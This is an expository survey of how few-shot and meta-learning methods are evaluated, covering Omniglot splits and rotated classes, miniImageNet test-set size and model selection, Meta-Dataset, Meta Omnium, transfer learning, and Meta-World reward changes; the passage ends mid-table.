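The characters in these experiments come from Omniglot, which contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each character, each by a different person. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, used it to compare people with machines. They took printed alphabets from the website omniglot.com and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to copy them with a mouse or trackpad. The dataset includes the pen movements as well as the finished pictures. Some of the alphabets, such as Korean and Greek, are in daily use, and others are invented, such as one from the television series *Futurama*.

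Lake and colleagues split Omniglot into a *background set* of 30 alphabets with 964 characters for training and an *evaluation set* of 20 alphabets with 659 characters. They divided the alphabets at random, except that they put the six most common ones, including Latin and Greek, in the background set. This made the test fairer to the human participants, who lived in the United States and would have already known Latin letters.

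The test used ten of the evaluation alphabets and 20 characters from each. One person's drawings of the 20 characters formed the support set, and another person's drawings of the same characters served as queries. Each alphabet had two such pairs of people, which gave 40 questions per alphabet and 400 in all. The 20 candidates always came from one alphabet, so these are *within-alphabet* episodes. Random guessing gets 5% of the questions right.

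Forty people took the test. Each answered one question from each alphabet, so nobody saw a character twice. Together they got 18 of 400 questions wrong, an error rate of 4.5%. Lake and colleagues later described this rate as an upper limit on human error, because the participants answered quickly and earned nothing extra for correct answers.

### The later protocol

Most meta-learning papers use a different test, which goes back to Vinyals and colleagues. They trained on 1,200 characters and tested on the remaining 423. They also rotated the drawings by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and each rotated version of a character counts as a separate class, which makes 4,800 training classes. Their episodes are *between-alphabet*, meaning the candidates can come from any of the test alphabets.

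| | Original task | Later protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Training characters | 964, from 30 alphabets | 1,200, from 38 alphabets |
| Training classes | 964 | 4,800, with rotations |
| Characters held out | 659, from 20 alphabets | 423, from 13 alphabets |
| Alphabets on both sides | none | one |
| Candidates in an episode | all from one alphabet | from any test alphabet |
| Test questions | 400 fixed questions | random episodes |

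Mixing alphabets makes the questions easier because a Tibetan letter doesn't look much like a Mongolian one. In a 20-way episode drawn from the 423 test characters, typically only one or two of the 19 wrong candidates come from the query's alphabet. By a rough calculation that ignores rotation, a system that could recognise scripts but not individual letters would answer about half of these questions correctly, but it would do no better than chance if all the candidates came from the same alphabet.

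*Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning* (Zou and Kurtz, 2024) measures this effect more cleanly, because its method has no background training that could differ between the two tests. The method describes the ink of each drawing as ten overlapping blobs, samples extra points from them, and measures how closely the points of two drawings coincide. In 20-way 1-shot episodes, it got 84.2% right with mixed alphabets and 71.0% within one alphabet, a difference of 13 percentage points from the choice of candidates alone. In 5-way episodes, the figures were 95.1% and 86.6%.

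Omniglot scores were hard to compare because different groups used different splits, image sizes and augmentation, as *Fast Adaptation in Generative Models with Generative Matching Networks* (2016) pointed out within a year or so of the original paper. Omniglot also had no official validation set, so researchers decided for themselves what to hold out. *How to train your MAML* (2018) set aside 50 characters, and *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* set aside five whole alphabets. *Gaussian Prototypical Networks for Few-Shot Learning on Omniglot* (2017) used no validation set and chose its best model by training accuracy, which is risky for any method that can memorise.

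### Did training and test share alphabets?

The letters of an alphabet tend to share a style, with similar strokes, proportions and decorations. If training includes 30 letters of an alphabet and the test uses the other 10, the test classes are new but drawn in a style the network has already seen. The network may already have learned which small differences separate letters in that alphabet, so a good score is weaker evidence of how well it would do on an unfamiliar script.

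Vinyals and colleagues say they pick each episode's characters "independent of alphabet", but they don't say whether any alphabet appears in both their training and test sets. Some later papers assumed that many do. *Model-Agnostic Learning to Meta-Learn* (2020), for example, describes the split as sampling characters without regard to alphabet, and builds new splits to keep the training and test alphabets separate.

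*Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* uses the same training and test characters, and its list of alphabets shows otherwise. Only Gurmukhi, a script used for Punjabi, is on both sides, with characters 1 to 41 in training and 42 to 45 in the test. The remaining test alphabets follow Gurmukhi in alphabetical order, from Kannada to ULOG, so it looks as if someone counted off the first 1,200 characters in a list and the cut happened to fall near the end of Gurmukhi. Only four of the 423 test characters come from an alphabet used in training, which can hardly have affected the scores.

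Other papers mixed the alphabets. *How to train your MAML* shuffled all the characters before dividing them, and *Meta-learning of Pooling Layers for Character Recognition* (2021) chose its 1,200 training characters at random "regardless of the alphabet". When a random quarter of the characters goes to the test set, nearly every alphabet has characters in both training and test. Even an alphabet of 14 characters, the smallest in Omniglot, has less than a 2% chance of landing entirely in one set. A score from such a split measures how well a model learns new letters in familiar scripts, but papers report it under the same name as scores from other splits.

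Even when training and test characters come from different alphabets, a test character can have nearly the same shape as one the network trained on. The split of Vinyals and colleagues puts Cyrillic in training and Old Church Slavonic, which is written in an older form of Cyrillic, in the test set. It also puts one style of Syriac script in training and another in the test set.

All of Omniglot's drawings also come from the same web page and drawing tool. Vinyals and colleagues trained matching networks on Omniglot that got 93.8% on 20-way 1-shot episodes of new Omniglot characters. The same networks got only 72% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ten candidates.

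### One network under four protocols

In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) retrained prototypical networks, then among the best meta-learners, on the original within-alphabet task. The table compares the results with the network's published between-alphabet score, people's scores, and the scores of two systems from the 2015 paper. One is an ordinary image classifier, trained to name the background characters and then used only to extract features. The other is Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which works out how a character might have been drawn. All figures are error rates, in percent, on 20-way 1-shot tests, so lower is better.

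| | 30 alphabets, 964 classes | 30 alphabets, 3,856 classes with rotations | Later protocol, 4,800 classes with rotations | Five alphabets, about 146 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test episodes | within alphabet | within alphabet | between alphabets | within alphabet |
| Prototypical networks | 13.7 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 30.1 |
| Ordinary classifier | 13.5 | – | – | 23.2 |
| BPL | 3.3 | – | – | 4.2 |
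| People | 4.5 | – | – | – |

The error rate of prototypical networks ranges from 4% to 30%, depending on the protocol. When they were trained on the original background set and tested on the same questions as people, they made three times as many mistakes as people did. Comparing the 4.0% from a different protocol with the 4.5% for people would wrongly suggest that the networks had reached human level.

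Each step between the columns reflects more than one change. The network trained on rotated classes also practised on 60 candidates at a time, while the other used 20 because no alphabet has 60 characters without rotations. Snell and colleagues had already found that harder training episodes help, so some of the drop from 13.7% to 6.0% may come from the extra candidates. The step from 6.0% to 4.0% combines mixed episodes with more training alphabets and different test characters. In the five-alphabet runs, training lasted for a fixed time instead of ending when validation results stopped improving, which may have made the network's 30% somewhat worse than necessary.

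On the original task, the meta-learner did no better than the ordinary classifier, and with five alphabets it did worse. In the tests of Vinyals and colleagues, however, matching networks scored 93.8% and a classifier's features 69.5%. With one example per class, matching and prototypical networks differ only in how they measure distance. The comparison is loose because the two classifiers were different networks, but it suggests that much of the advantage of training on episodes depended on having thousands of classes to make episodes from.

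The difference between protocols was still larger for the variational homoencoder, a network that can also generate new drawings. Its error rate was 4.8% between alphabets and 18.7% within them. *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (Shyam, Gupta and Dukkipati, 2017) reports an exception, a network trained with heavy augmentation that had error rates of 2.5% between alphabets and 1.5% within them.

### What Bayesian Program Learning already knows

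BPL treats a character as a small program for moving a pen. The program specifies a number of strokes, the simple movements that make up each stroke, and how the strokes connect, for example that the second begins partway along the first. Running the program twice gives two slightly different drawings of the same character. If $\psi$ is the program, $t_m$ the pen movements of drawing $m$, and $I_m$ the resulting image, the model gives $M$ drawings of one character the probability

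$$P(\psi, t_1,\dots,t_M, I_1,\dots,I_M) = P(\psi)\prod_{m=1}^{M} P(t_m \mid \psi)\,P(I_m \mid t_m)$$

The first factor, $P(\psi)$, describes which characters are plausible. $P(t_m \mid \psi)$ describes how much the pen movements vary between drawings of the same character, and $P(I_m \mid t_m)$ describes how those movements produce ink on the page.

BPL estimates these distributions from the background alphabets, using the recorded pen movements. It cuts the strokes into about 55,000 short movements and groups them into a library of 1,250 basic ones. At test time it receives only images. To answer a question, it searches for programs that could have produced one drawing, adjusts the best of them to fit a second drawing, and computes how probable the second is given the first. It does this for all 20 candidates and chooses the one with the highest score.

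Lake and colleagues disabled parts of BPL to find out which knowledge mattered. When they disrupted what it had learned about plausible characters, its error rate rose only from 3.3% to 3.5%. When they disrupted what it had learned about variation between drawings of one character, the error rate rose to 11.0%. A version that had to draw every character in a single stroke had an error rate of 14.0%. So on this test, BPL gained much more from knowing how much drawings of the same character can vary than from knowing which strokes are common in the world's alphabets. It can still use its knowledge of variation when the test classes are disjoint from the training classes.

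BPL's small lead over people could easily be due to chance, since its error rate of 3.3% is 13 mistakes in 400, against 18 for people. Its result with five alphabets is more impressive. Lake and colleagues tried two sets of five, both including Latin and Greek, and BPL's error rates were 4.3% and 4.0%. They argue that using five alphabets is closer to human experience, since most people can read only one or a few.

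But the comparison with neural networks is unequal. BPL could learn from pen movements, while the networks had only images. Its designers also built in the idea that characters consist of strokes, which a network has to discover from the data. The five-alphabet result therefore shows how little background data a system with suitable assumptions needs, not that BPL is better at discovering what characters are.

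### Are rotated classes fair?

*Contrastive-to-Self-Supervised* (2026), which trains networks to judge how similar two scripts are, rotates Omniglot drawings by up to 10 degrees as ordinary augmentation and still counts the result as the same character. In the later protocol, each quarter turn creates a new class, so one character yields four classes without any new drawings.

The argument for rotated classes is that they help with the real test. When Lake and colleagues retrained the network with them, it made fewer than half as many errors on the same test questions, which used upright characters from alphabets it had never seen. Some real scripts also treat a rotated letter as a new one. In Inuktitut and Ojibwe, both of which are in Omniglot, turning a symbol changes its vowel.

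Lake and colleagues object to creating extra classes by rotating characters, because nobody learns to read this way. They want to know whether a machine can learn from as little experience as a person. Even the 30 original alphabets are far more than most people know, and rotation multiplies the number of characters by four. They do accept small random distortions during training as a stand-in for the human visual system, which already copes with changes of size and position.

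That argument depends on how one counts experience. Hlynsson and colleagues point out that people who can recognise a puffin after seeing one picture draw on a great deal of earlier experience. Likewise, an adult who can read only the Latin alphabet has spent decades looking at objects, drawings and other people's handwriting, while a network starts from random weights and trains on 964 characters. There is no obvious way to convert one kind of experience into the other, so neither 964 nor 3,856 classes can be treated as equivalent to human experience.

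Whether rotation is fair therefore depends on the claim being made. It is a legitimate way to build a system that learns new characters from one drawing, because the test characters are still new, but it is not fair to credit the learning method when a network trained with rotated classes outperforms one trained without them.

Rotating the test characters as well is harder to defend, since it changes the test itself. *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* turned its 423 test characters into 1,692 classes. *Gaussian Prototypical Networks for Few-Shot Learning on Omniglot* acknowledges that a symmetrical character then becomes several classes that look the same. If a circle and a circle after a quarter turn are both candidates, the drawings can't show which label is right. This is rare, because with 1,692 classes a given character has only about a 3% chance of sharing a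 20-way episode with a rotated version of itself, and most characters are not symmetrical. But it keeps the highest achievable accuracy slightly below 100%, and the best systems differ by only fractions of a point.

### The within-alphabet record since then

Lake and colleagues reported in 2019 that no neural network had yet matched people on the original task under the original training conditions. The best network under those conditions, a recursive cortical network, had an error rate of 7.3%. Shyam and colleagues' network, which compares two drawings by shifting its attention back and forth between them, had reached 1.5%, but its training included rotated classes and random distortions.

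*A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) removed this qualification. Its network is a transformer that divides two drawings into small patches, relates the patches within each drawing and then between the two, and estimates the probability that both drawings show the same character. For each query, it picks the support drawing with the highest probability. Trained on the 964 background characters with no augmentation, it answered 97.5% of the questions correctly, making 10 mistakes, compared with 13 for BPL and 18 for people.

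They also report a score of 100%, which they reached by using the fact that the 20 queries from one person's drawings show 20 different characters. The system answers the queries together by finding the best one-to-one pairing with the support drawings, so a confident answer to one query eliminates a candidate from the others. Somebody using the system to identify a single unknown letter couldn't do this. Neither could the people in the original experiment, who each saw only one question per alphabet, so the 97.5% is the figure to compare with human performance.

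Polis and Ilin also departed from the original rules, under which all learning should use the background set. They decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on the ten evaluation alphabets that the 400 questions don't use. The network never trained on those alphabets, and the test alphabets were used neither for training nor for deciding when to stop, so any benefit is probably small.

The same network's results with five background alphabets show how much rotated classes can matter. The percentages of correct answers below are for questions answered one at a time.

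| Training data | No rotated classes | Rotated classes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 alphabets | 97.5 | 98.25 |
| Five alphabets | 79 | 95.1 |

The rotations add less than one point with 30 alphabets but 16 points with five, which brings the network almost level with BPL's accuracy of about 95.8%. In 2019 Lake and colleagues wrote that strong built-in assumptions about strokes and their causes were "so far necessary" for learning from so little background. The later result weakens that claim, since the network has no built-in assumptions about strokes. One could reply that rotation is also an assumption, introduced through the data rather than the network's design.

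Polis and Ilin also tested whether BPL's advantage might come from its access to pen movements. They gave a version of their network the points along each pen stroke instead of the picture. This version did worse than the one given pictures, with 85.5% correct after training on 30 alphabets and 44.7% after five, both without rotations. Pen data evidently don't help a network much if it isn't designed to use them. Polis and Ilin suspect that the picture version did better because its first layers recognise a shape wherever it appears in the image.

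Hand-written rules about strokes can work well without meta-training. *A Theory of Human-Like Few-Shot Learning* (2023) describes a program that splits each character into strokes, fits a smooth curve to each, brings the two characters to the same size and position, and measures how far apart the matching points are. It chooses the candidate at the smallest distance and gets 92.25% right on the original dataset's 20-way 1-shot test, compared with 86.3% for prototypical networks trained on 30 alphabets. The program doesn't learn what a character is from other alphabets, because its programmers built that knowledge in.

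Zou and Kurtz use no background data because, in their view, extensive earlier training sidesteps the point of one-shot learning, which is to perform well with minimal information. They concede that their own method also has some knowledge built in, since it assumes that characters consist of a few local parts and tolerates small shifts. They also chose its settings, such as the number of blobs, by trying several values on a validation set. Their 71.0% within alphabets is well below the results of trained networks, and gives a rough idea of how much of those results can come from the support drawing and a few general assumptions.

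The original task now barely separates good systems. The best networks make ten mistakes or fewer on its 400 questions, so a few ambiguous drawings could decide their ranking. Researchers still use Omniglot for other purposes, with new splits. *Contrastive-to-Self-Supervised* divides the scripts by their history into three non-overlapping groups: 15 invented or modern scripts for training with labels, 25 historical scripts for training without labels, and ten other historical scripts for evaluation.

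## How different should test tasks be from training tasks?

Keeping test classes out of meta-training also means that test tasks come from a different pool than training tasks. In *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) call a test *in-distribution* if its training and test tasks $T$ come from the same distribution, so that $P_{\text{train}}(T) = P_{\text{test}}(T)$, and *out-of-distribution* if the two distributions differ. Most meta-learning theory covers only the in-distribution case, including Yin and colleagues' bound on the expected error on new tasks. But by this definition the usual few-shot image benchmarks are out-of-distribution, even those that split their classes at random.

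### Why a random split of classes isn't a random split of tasks

In ordinary machine learning, researchers shuffle their examples and set some aside, and both parts are then samples from the same distribution. One might expect the same of miniImageNet, which divides its 100 classes at random. But a meta-learner trains on tasks, and a 5-way task is a list of five classes, $(c_1, \dots, c_5)$. If each numbering of the classes counts as a separate task, the 64 training classes can form

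$$64 \times 63 \times 62 \times 61 \times 60 \approx 9.1 \times 10^8$$

tasks. For an in-distribution test, the researchers would have to divide lists like these at random, and many classes would then turn up in both training and test.

The training and test tasks in miniImageNet are very unlikely to have been drawn from a single distribution. If every task picked five of the 100 classes at random, one task would have about a 10% chance of containing only training classes. A thousand tasks in a row would practically never do so, and meta-training normally uses more than a thousand. The 100 classes could instead be a small sample from a far larger pool, but then a thousand tasks would contain up to 5,000 different classes, whereas miniImageNet's training tasks keep reusing the same 64. Setlur and colleagues prove a general version of this argument, which assumes only that every class has some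 minimum probability.

The argument doesn't show that the shift is large. When classes are split at random, accuracy on the test classes still equals, on average, accuracy on other new classes from the same source. The test is a weaker guide to performance on tasks that mix old and new classes, which a system may well face in real use.

### Rankings on the two kinds of test

The distinction matters because a method can do well on one kind of test and worse on the other. Setlur and colleagues compared prototypical networks with three other meta-learners. Two were versions of MetaOptNet, which fits a simple classifier to the support features in each episode, using either ridge regression or a support vector machine (SVM). The third was a variant of MAML that needs less computation because it leaves out second derivatives.

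They used two in-distribution tests. In FEMNIST, a collection of handwriting, each task is to recognise the characters of one writer, and the researchers divided about 3,500 writers at random. In Zappos, a collection of shoe photographs, each task is to pick out the shoes with two particular attributes, such as a high heel and an open toe. They drew pairs from the same 36 attributes for training and test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with one support example per class for FEMNIST and five for the others.

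| Method | FEMNIST | Zappos, 1,000 training tasks | Zappos, 50 training tasks | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 94.72 | 86.58 | 77.67 | 76.22 |
| MetaOptNet, ridge regression | 94.71 | 85.56 | 74.75 | 77.20 |
| MetaOptNet, SVM | 94.22 | 85.12 | 74.06 | 77.72 |
| First-order MAML | – | 80.14 | 69.85 | 75.96 |

Prototypical networks rank first or tie for first on the in-distribution tests and rank third on miniImageNet. The FEMNIST result is weak evidence because the three scores lie within half a point of each other and each has a margin of about ±0.4 points. The differences are clearer on Zappos, especially with 50 training tasks, where prototypical networks beat the SVM version by 3.6 points.

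However, shoes and miniImageNet differ in more than the distribution of tasks. When Setlur and colleagues tested on shoe attributes that had not appeared in training, prototypical networks still beat the SVM version, 74.67% to 72.84%. So a shift in the tasks can't by itself explain why the ranking on miniImageNet is different. Something about shoes, or about tasks with only two classes, may favour prototypical networks.

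A comparison within one dataset is better evidence. The researchers found about 700 unused photographs for each of miniImageNet's 64 training classes and built test episodes from them. They ran the same trained networks on these episodes and on the usual ones with new classes, and did much the same with three other benchmarks. The methods' ranking often changed here too. Among the four meta-learners, prototypical networks again came first on the old classes. Two methods that start from an ordinary classifier beat all four on new classes but did not beat the best of them on old ones.

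Some popular training tricks also raised accuracy on new classes but lowered it on new photographs of the training classes. One was training on more classes at a time than the test uses, which Snell and colleagues had recommended for prototypical networks. Another was using the same few support photographs of each class throughout training.

Setlur and colleagues take such trade-offs as a sign that the algorithm has partly failed to learn what the tasks have in common. Another explanation is that stored knowledge improves scores more when the test uses old classes. A network that already recognises robins and ferrets needs the support set only to learn which number labels each one in the current episode. With new classes, it also has to learn what each class looks like from one or a few photographs. The Zappos test has a similar weakness, because only 16 of the attribute pairs in the test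 tasks were still new to the network after 1,000 training tasks.

In-distribution tests are right for some uses. A phone keyboard that adapts to a new owner's handwriting still reads the same alphabet, so it should use whatever it has stored about that alphabet. Testing under a shift is useful because people often want a system for problems nobody has listed in advance, and because a test on familiar classes can't distinguish learning a class from recognising it. The out-of-distribution score is more relevant to the ability to learn something new, though it is harder to measure reliably.

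### Choosing a model without looking at the test

During meta-training, researchers save a copy of the network after each epoch (one round of training). They usually later test the copy with the highest accuracy on the validation classes. This works well in an in-distribution setting, where validation and test tasks come from the same distribution. In miniImageNet, the validation classes differ from both the training and test classes, so the copy that does best on the validation classes may not do best on the test classes.

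Setlur and colleagues followed a prototypical network that trained on all 64 miniImageNet classes at once. Its validation accuracy generally kept rising or stayed level, while its test accuracy began to fall after epoch 30. They measured the disagreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares saved copies of the network in pairs. The coefficient is the share of pairs that validation and test accuracy rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Over the copies saved after epoch 30 it was about −0.12, which means that the copy with higher validation accuracy also had higher test accuracy in slightly less than half of the pairs.

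On FC100, a benchmark of small photographs, choosing by validation accuracy cost each method between 0.7 and 1.2 points compared with its best saved copy. The best copies of different methods often differed by less than 1.5 points, so an unlucky choice could change which method seemed to win. (Nobody could use the best copy in a real evaluation, since finding it requires the test answers.)

One alternative is to choose a model by its accuracy on new photographs of the training classes. This worked for prototypical networks on tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark, because accuracy on training classes and new classes rose together. On CIFAR-FS, another set of small photographs, the SVM method kept improving on the training classes after epoch 20 but got worse on new ones, so using the validation classes was better. Setlur and colleagues recommend considering both, but they have no rule for predicting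 which will work.

### Twenty test classes are too few

MiniImageNet, CIFAR-FS and FC100 each have only 20 test classes. To measure how the choice of classes affects comparisons between networks, Setlur and colleagues took a trained prototypical network and a trained ridge-regression network whose accuracies differed by half a percentage point over 120 unused ImageNet classes. They drew 20 of those classes at random 100 times and compared the networks on 20,000 tasks for each draw. In 15% of the draws, the worse network scored higher. In 25%, the better network's lead exceeded its lead over all 120 classes by more than half a point. The table shows how these figures changed under other conditions.

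| True difference, in points | Training classes | Test classes | Wrong network ahead | Lead exaggerated by over 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 20 of 120 | 15% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 64 | 20 of 552 | 20% | 24% |
| 1.0 | 64 | 20 of 552 | 10% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 351 | 20 of 552 | 9% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 351 | 160 of 552 | 0% | 1% |

For comparison, when they tested two ordinary image classifiers with the same true difference on 100 random pictures per class, the worse one scored higher 3% of the time. Only adding test classes would make the meta-learners' rankings more reliable. Running more episodes would hardly help, since 20,000 tasks already give a precise average for a particular set of 20 classes. Some influential methods improved on their predecessors by less than one point, so rankings from the smaller benchmarks deserve little trust unless larger ones confirm them.

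### From new classes to new datasets

Benchmarks differ in how far the test tasks are from the training tasks. They are close in MiniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, which each divide the classes of a single collection at random. A random division can put one breed of dog in training and a similar breed in the test, much as random splits of Omniglot put letters of the same alphabet in both.

TieredImageNet and FC100 avoid this by dividing broader categories, so that related classes stay together. TieredImageNet also has 351 training classes and 160 test classes, which makes it much better for comparing methods than FC100, which has 20 test classes. Validation and test rankings agreed only weakly on both FC100 and CIFAR-FS. CIFAR-FS divides its classes at random, so a greater distance between training and test tasks might make validation less useful, but it isn't the whole explanation for the poor choices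 above.

Meta-Dataset goes further and holds out whole collections of images. It has ten test sources, including photographs of birds, aircraft and fungi, quick sketches, and Omniglot characters. For each episode, the testers choose a source, then some of its classes, then the support and query images. Most sources also supply training classes, so only the classes are new at test time. Others, such as traffic signs, supply no training classes, so a system has to classify an unfamiliar kind of image.

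*Meta Omnium*, a 2023 benchmark by Bohdal, Tian and colleagues, adds different kinds of problem. Systems must name the object in a picture, outline it, or locate points on an animal's body. Some datasets supply both training and test classes, and others are used only for validation or only for testing. Researchers choose among versions of a system by their combined accuracy on new classes from the training datasets and on separate validation datasets. Meta-Dataset has no separate validation datasets.

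Scores on familiar and unfamiliar datasets are not directly comparable, because one group may be easier. *Meta Omnium* provides a check by including a network that trains from scratch on each episode's support set and so has no stored knowledge. The table gives percentage accuracy in naming objects for systems trained only on this kind of problem. The last two columns show each system's accuracy minus the from-scratch network's.

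| Method | New classes, familiar datasets | Unfamiliar datasets | Gain, familiar | Gain, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 31.5 | 42.0 | – | – |
| MAML | 58.7 | 61.6 | 27.2 | 19.6 |
| Prototypical networks | 70.4 | 59.4 | 38.9 | 17.4 |
| Meta-Curvature, a MAML variant | 64.8 | 61.4 | 33.3 | 19.4 |

The benefit of MAML's earlier training falls by about a quarter on unfamiliar datasets, even though its raw accuracy rises. Training from scratch improves even more on these datasets, so they must be easier. For prototypical networks, the benefit falls by more than half. They still do best on average over all three kinds of problem, on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets, but they lose their lead in naming objects on the unfamiliar ones.

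The most distant test in *Meta Omnium* holds out all tasks that involve predicting a number, such as the angle of an object. Bohdal and colleagues gave support examples from four such datasets to systems trained on naming, outlining and locating things in images. In several cases, the systems did no better than always answering with the average. Failure on tasks this far from training is weak evidence about whether a system can learn new classes of objects, which other parts of the benchmark test separately.

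### Ordinary pretrained models against meta-learners

Researchers can also use unfamiliar tasks to test whether meta-learning is worth the trouble. The obvious alternative is *transfer learning*, in which engineers train an ordinary classifier on a large image collection, then continue training it on a new task's few labelled examples. In 2021, Dumoulin, Houlsby and colleagues compared the two approaches in *A Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark to Compare Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches*. Their benchmark, VTAB+MD, combines Meta-Dataset with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), whose tasks range from recognising pets to reading satellite and retina images. They removed overlaps between the two, for example by using ImageNet only for training.

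Big Transfer (BiT), a large ordinary classifier that adapts to new tasks through further training, was the best system overall. When trained only on ImageNet, it beat all the other systems by at least 3.5 percentage points on Meta-Dataset and 10.4 on VTAB. When trained on 300 million images, it led by 7.8 and 14.4 points.

Much of BiT's advantage on Meta-Dataset came from its larger network and images. Episodic training has to process a whole support set at once, which makes large networks and high-resolution images hard to fit into memory. When Dumoulin and colleagues reduced BiT's network and image size to those typical of few-shot research, the best meta-learners beat it on Meta-Dataset but still lost to it on VTAB. VTAB gives each system 1,000 labelled examples per task, which is far more than a few-shot learner normally gets and favours methods that can train for many steps. A meta-learner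 that does worse on VTAB could therefore still be better at learning from five examples.

Even the large BiT scored lower than some of the meta-learners on Omniglot and on QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. One of them had been trained on similar drawings. Another, CrossTransformers, had been trained only on ImageNet photographs and still beat the version of BiT trained on 300 million images. In that case, the way of learning probably mattered more than the amount of stored knowledge.

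Stored knowledge mattered a great deal for birds and aircraft. When the researchers removed all classes related to aircraft, birds and fungi, about 3% of BiT's 300 million images, accuracy on the aircraft and bird tests dropped sharply. Removing only exact copies of test pictures made almost no difference. A pretrained model can therefore have learned about the subjects of a test dataset even when the benchmark's training set excludes that dataset. This is harder to check when developers don't disclose their data.

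*Meta Omnium* reached the opposite conclusion about transfer learning in 2023. Its best meta-learners clearly beat ordinary pretraining followed by further training. But all methods in that study used the same small network and the same modest training data, and transfer learning got only 20 training steps on each new task, compared with 500 for BiT on Meta-Dataset. The two results are compatible if meta-learning helps most when data and computing power are limited. They don't show which approach would win if someone trained a meta-learner on BiT's scale.

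### New goals and new skills for a robot arm

In reinforcement learning, a new task can be a small variation on a training task or require an entirely new skill. Early benchmarks mostly used small variations, such as making a simulated animal run at a different speed. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) argued in *Meta-World* that nobody could expect a robot trained only on variations of running to quickly learn to open a door. They built 50 families of tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a door, closing a drawer or pushing a puck. Within each family, the positions of objects and goals vary.

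The simplest test, ML1, uses one family of tasks. The robot arm trains on 50 arrangements of objects and goals, and the test uses 50 others. ML10 trains on ten families and tests on five new ones, and ML45 trains on 45 and tests on five new ones. The designers chose training families that resemble the test families, so the tests measure transfer to related skills.

ML1 hides the goal's coordinates from the robot. If the robot had them, one fixed rule, such as "push the puck to these coordinates", would solve every task at the first attempt, including tasks with new goals. The robot wouldn't have to learn anything during the test. When the goal is hidden, the same observation calls for different movements in different tasks, so the robot has to try things and use the rewards to find the goal. Hiding the goal makes the tasks mutually exclusive, as shuffling class numbers does in image episodes.

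Varying the objects' positions guards against another shortcut. If doors always stood in one place and drawers in another, the robot could memorise a movement for each place. Yu and colleagues warn that camera images could bring the problem back, because a picture may reveal the task before the robot has tried anything.

The 2021 revision of "Meta-World" reports results for MAML and RL², a recurrent network that takes its own past actions and rewards as input. On ML10, RL² succeeded in 86.9% of attempts on the training families and 35.8% on the new ones, while MAML succeeded in 44.4% and 31.6%. RL² therefore led by 42.5 points on the training families but by only about four on the new ones. These figures are averages of maximum success rates, so they are higher than the scores one would expect from a single version of each system chosen in advance.

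With only five test families, one easy family can add up to 20 points to the score. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) gives results by family for a MAML run that ended at 13.2% on the test families. The robot closed doors in 42% of attempts, after training on opening them, and swept an object into a hole in 20%, after training on sweeping. It opened drawers in 4% of attempts and never placed an object on a shelf or pulled a lever. Closing doors alone contributed 8.4 of the 13.2 points.

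### An undocumented change to Meta-World

Some published comparisons on Meta-World were wrong because researchers copied older results into their tables next to new ones obtained with different reward functions. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) found that the maintainers had replaced all the reward functions without documenting the change. For picking up and placing an object, the reward for success in one time step fell from about 1,200 to 10. The new rewards were also on similar scales across task families, which made it easier to train one system on many families.

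The effect was largest in *multi-task* learning, where robots train and test on the same families. A published table put a newer method, MOORE, 17 points ahead of Soft Modularization, at 88.7% to 71.8%, but MOORE's figure came from the new rewards and Soft Modularization's from the old. When McLean and colleagues ran both with the new rewards, Soft Modularization got 84.9% and MOORE 83.2%.

The change in rewards mattered less for meta-learning. MAML did about equally well with the old and new rewards on ML10 and ML45, while RL² did much worse with the old ones, probably because it takes the raw reward as an input. With the new rewards, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. Both had modest success on new families, and MAML's success hardly changed whether it trained on 10, 25 or 45 families. This is a little surprising, since more varied training usually helps, but even 45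 families may be too few to cover what a new one requires.

*Meta-World+* lets researchers choose either set of rewards and state which one they used. It also sets the goal coordinates to zero in all its meta-learning tests, which removes another possible difference between studies. Not all researchers follow this rule.

### Where Meta-World scores stand in late 2026

In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) report success rates above 50% on the new task families of both ML10 and ML45, well ahead of the other methods they ran. Their agent updates a memory by gradient descent while it acts and keeps summaries of earlier runs. They hide the goal in ML1 but show it in ML10 and ML45, which they describe as the standard convention.

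One of their own experiments shows why that matters. When they switched off the memory updates within each run but kept the summaries, success hardly changed on ML10, where the goal was visible. On the ML1 pushing task, where the goal was hidden, the agent did much worse in its first run and still had not caught up after 25 runs. The ML10 score therefore depends little on the learning mechanism the method is named for. The agent may still have learned something from the summaries, but on ML10 it mainly demonstrates a general skill at moving objects, including unfamiliar ones, to visible goals.

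Other recent studies change the test differently. *MATE* (2026) describes "ML10" as a random choice among ten families, with goal information in the observations. One of the ten is sweeping an object into a hole, which the usual ML10 reserves for testing. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) does hold out new families, but its system, DAMI, learns by imitation and gets further training on a few examples of each new task. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) reports the best overall result among nine methods on Meta-World, but the result is for "zero-shot" performance, whereas McLean and colleagues allow ten practice runs before scoring.

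In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent called MetaBFM estimates which task it faces and revises the estimate as it acts. The table compares its ML45 result with the others. All figures are the percentage of attempts on new task families that succeeded.

| Method | Conditions | ML10 | ML45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL², 2021 | trial and error, maximum success rates | 35.8 | 33.3 |
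| MAML, 2021 | trial and error, maximum success rates | 31.6 | 39.9 |
| MAML, 2025 | trial and error, end of training | 13.2 | – |
| DAMI, 2026 | imitation, further training on each task | 56.8 | 37.5 |
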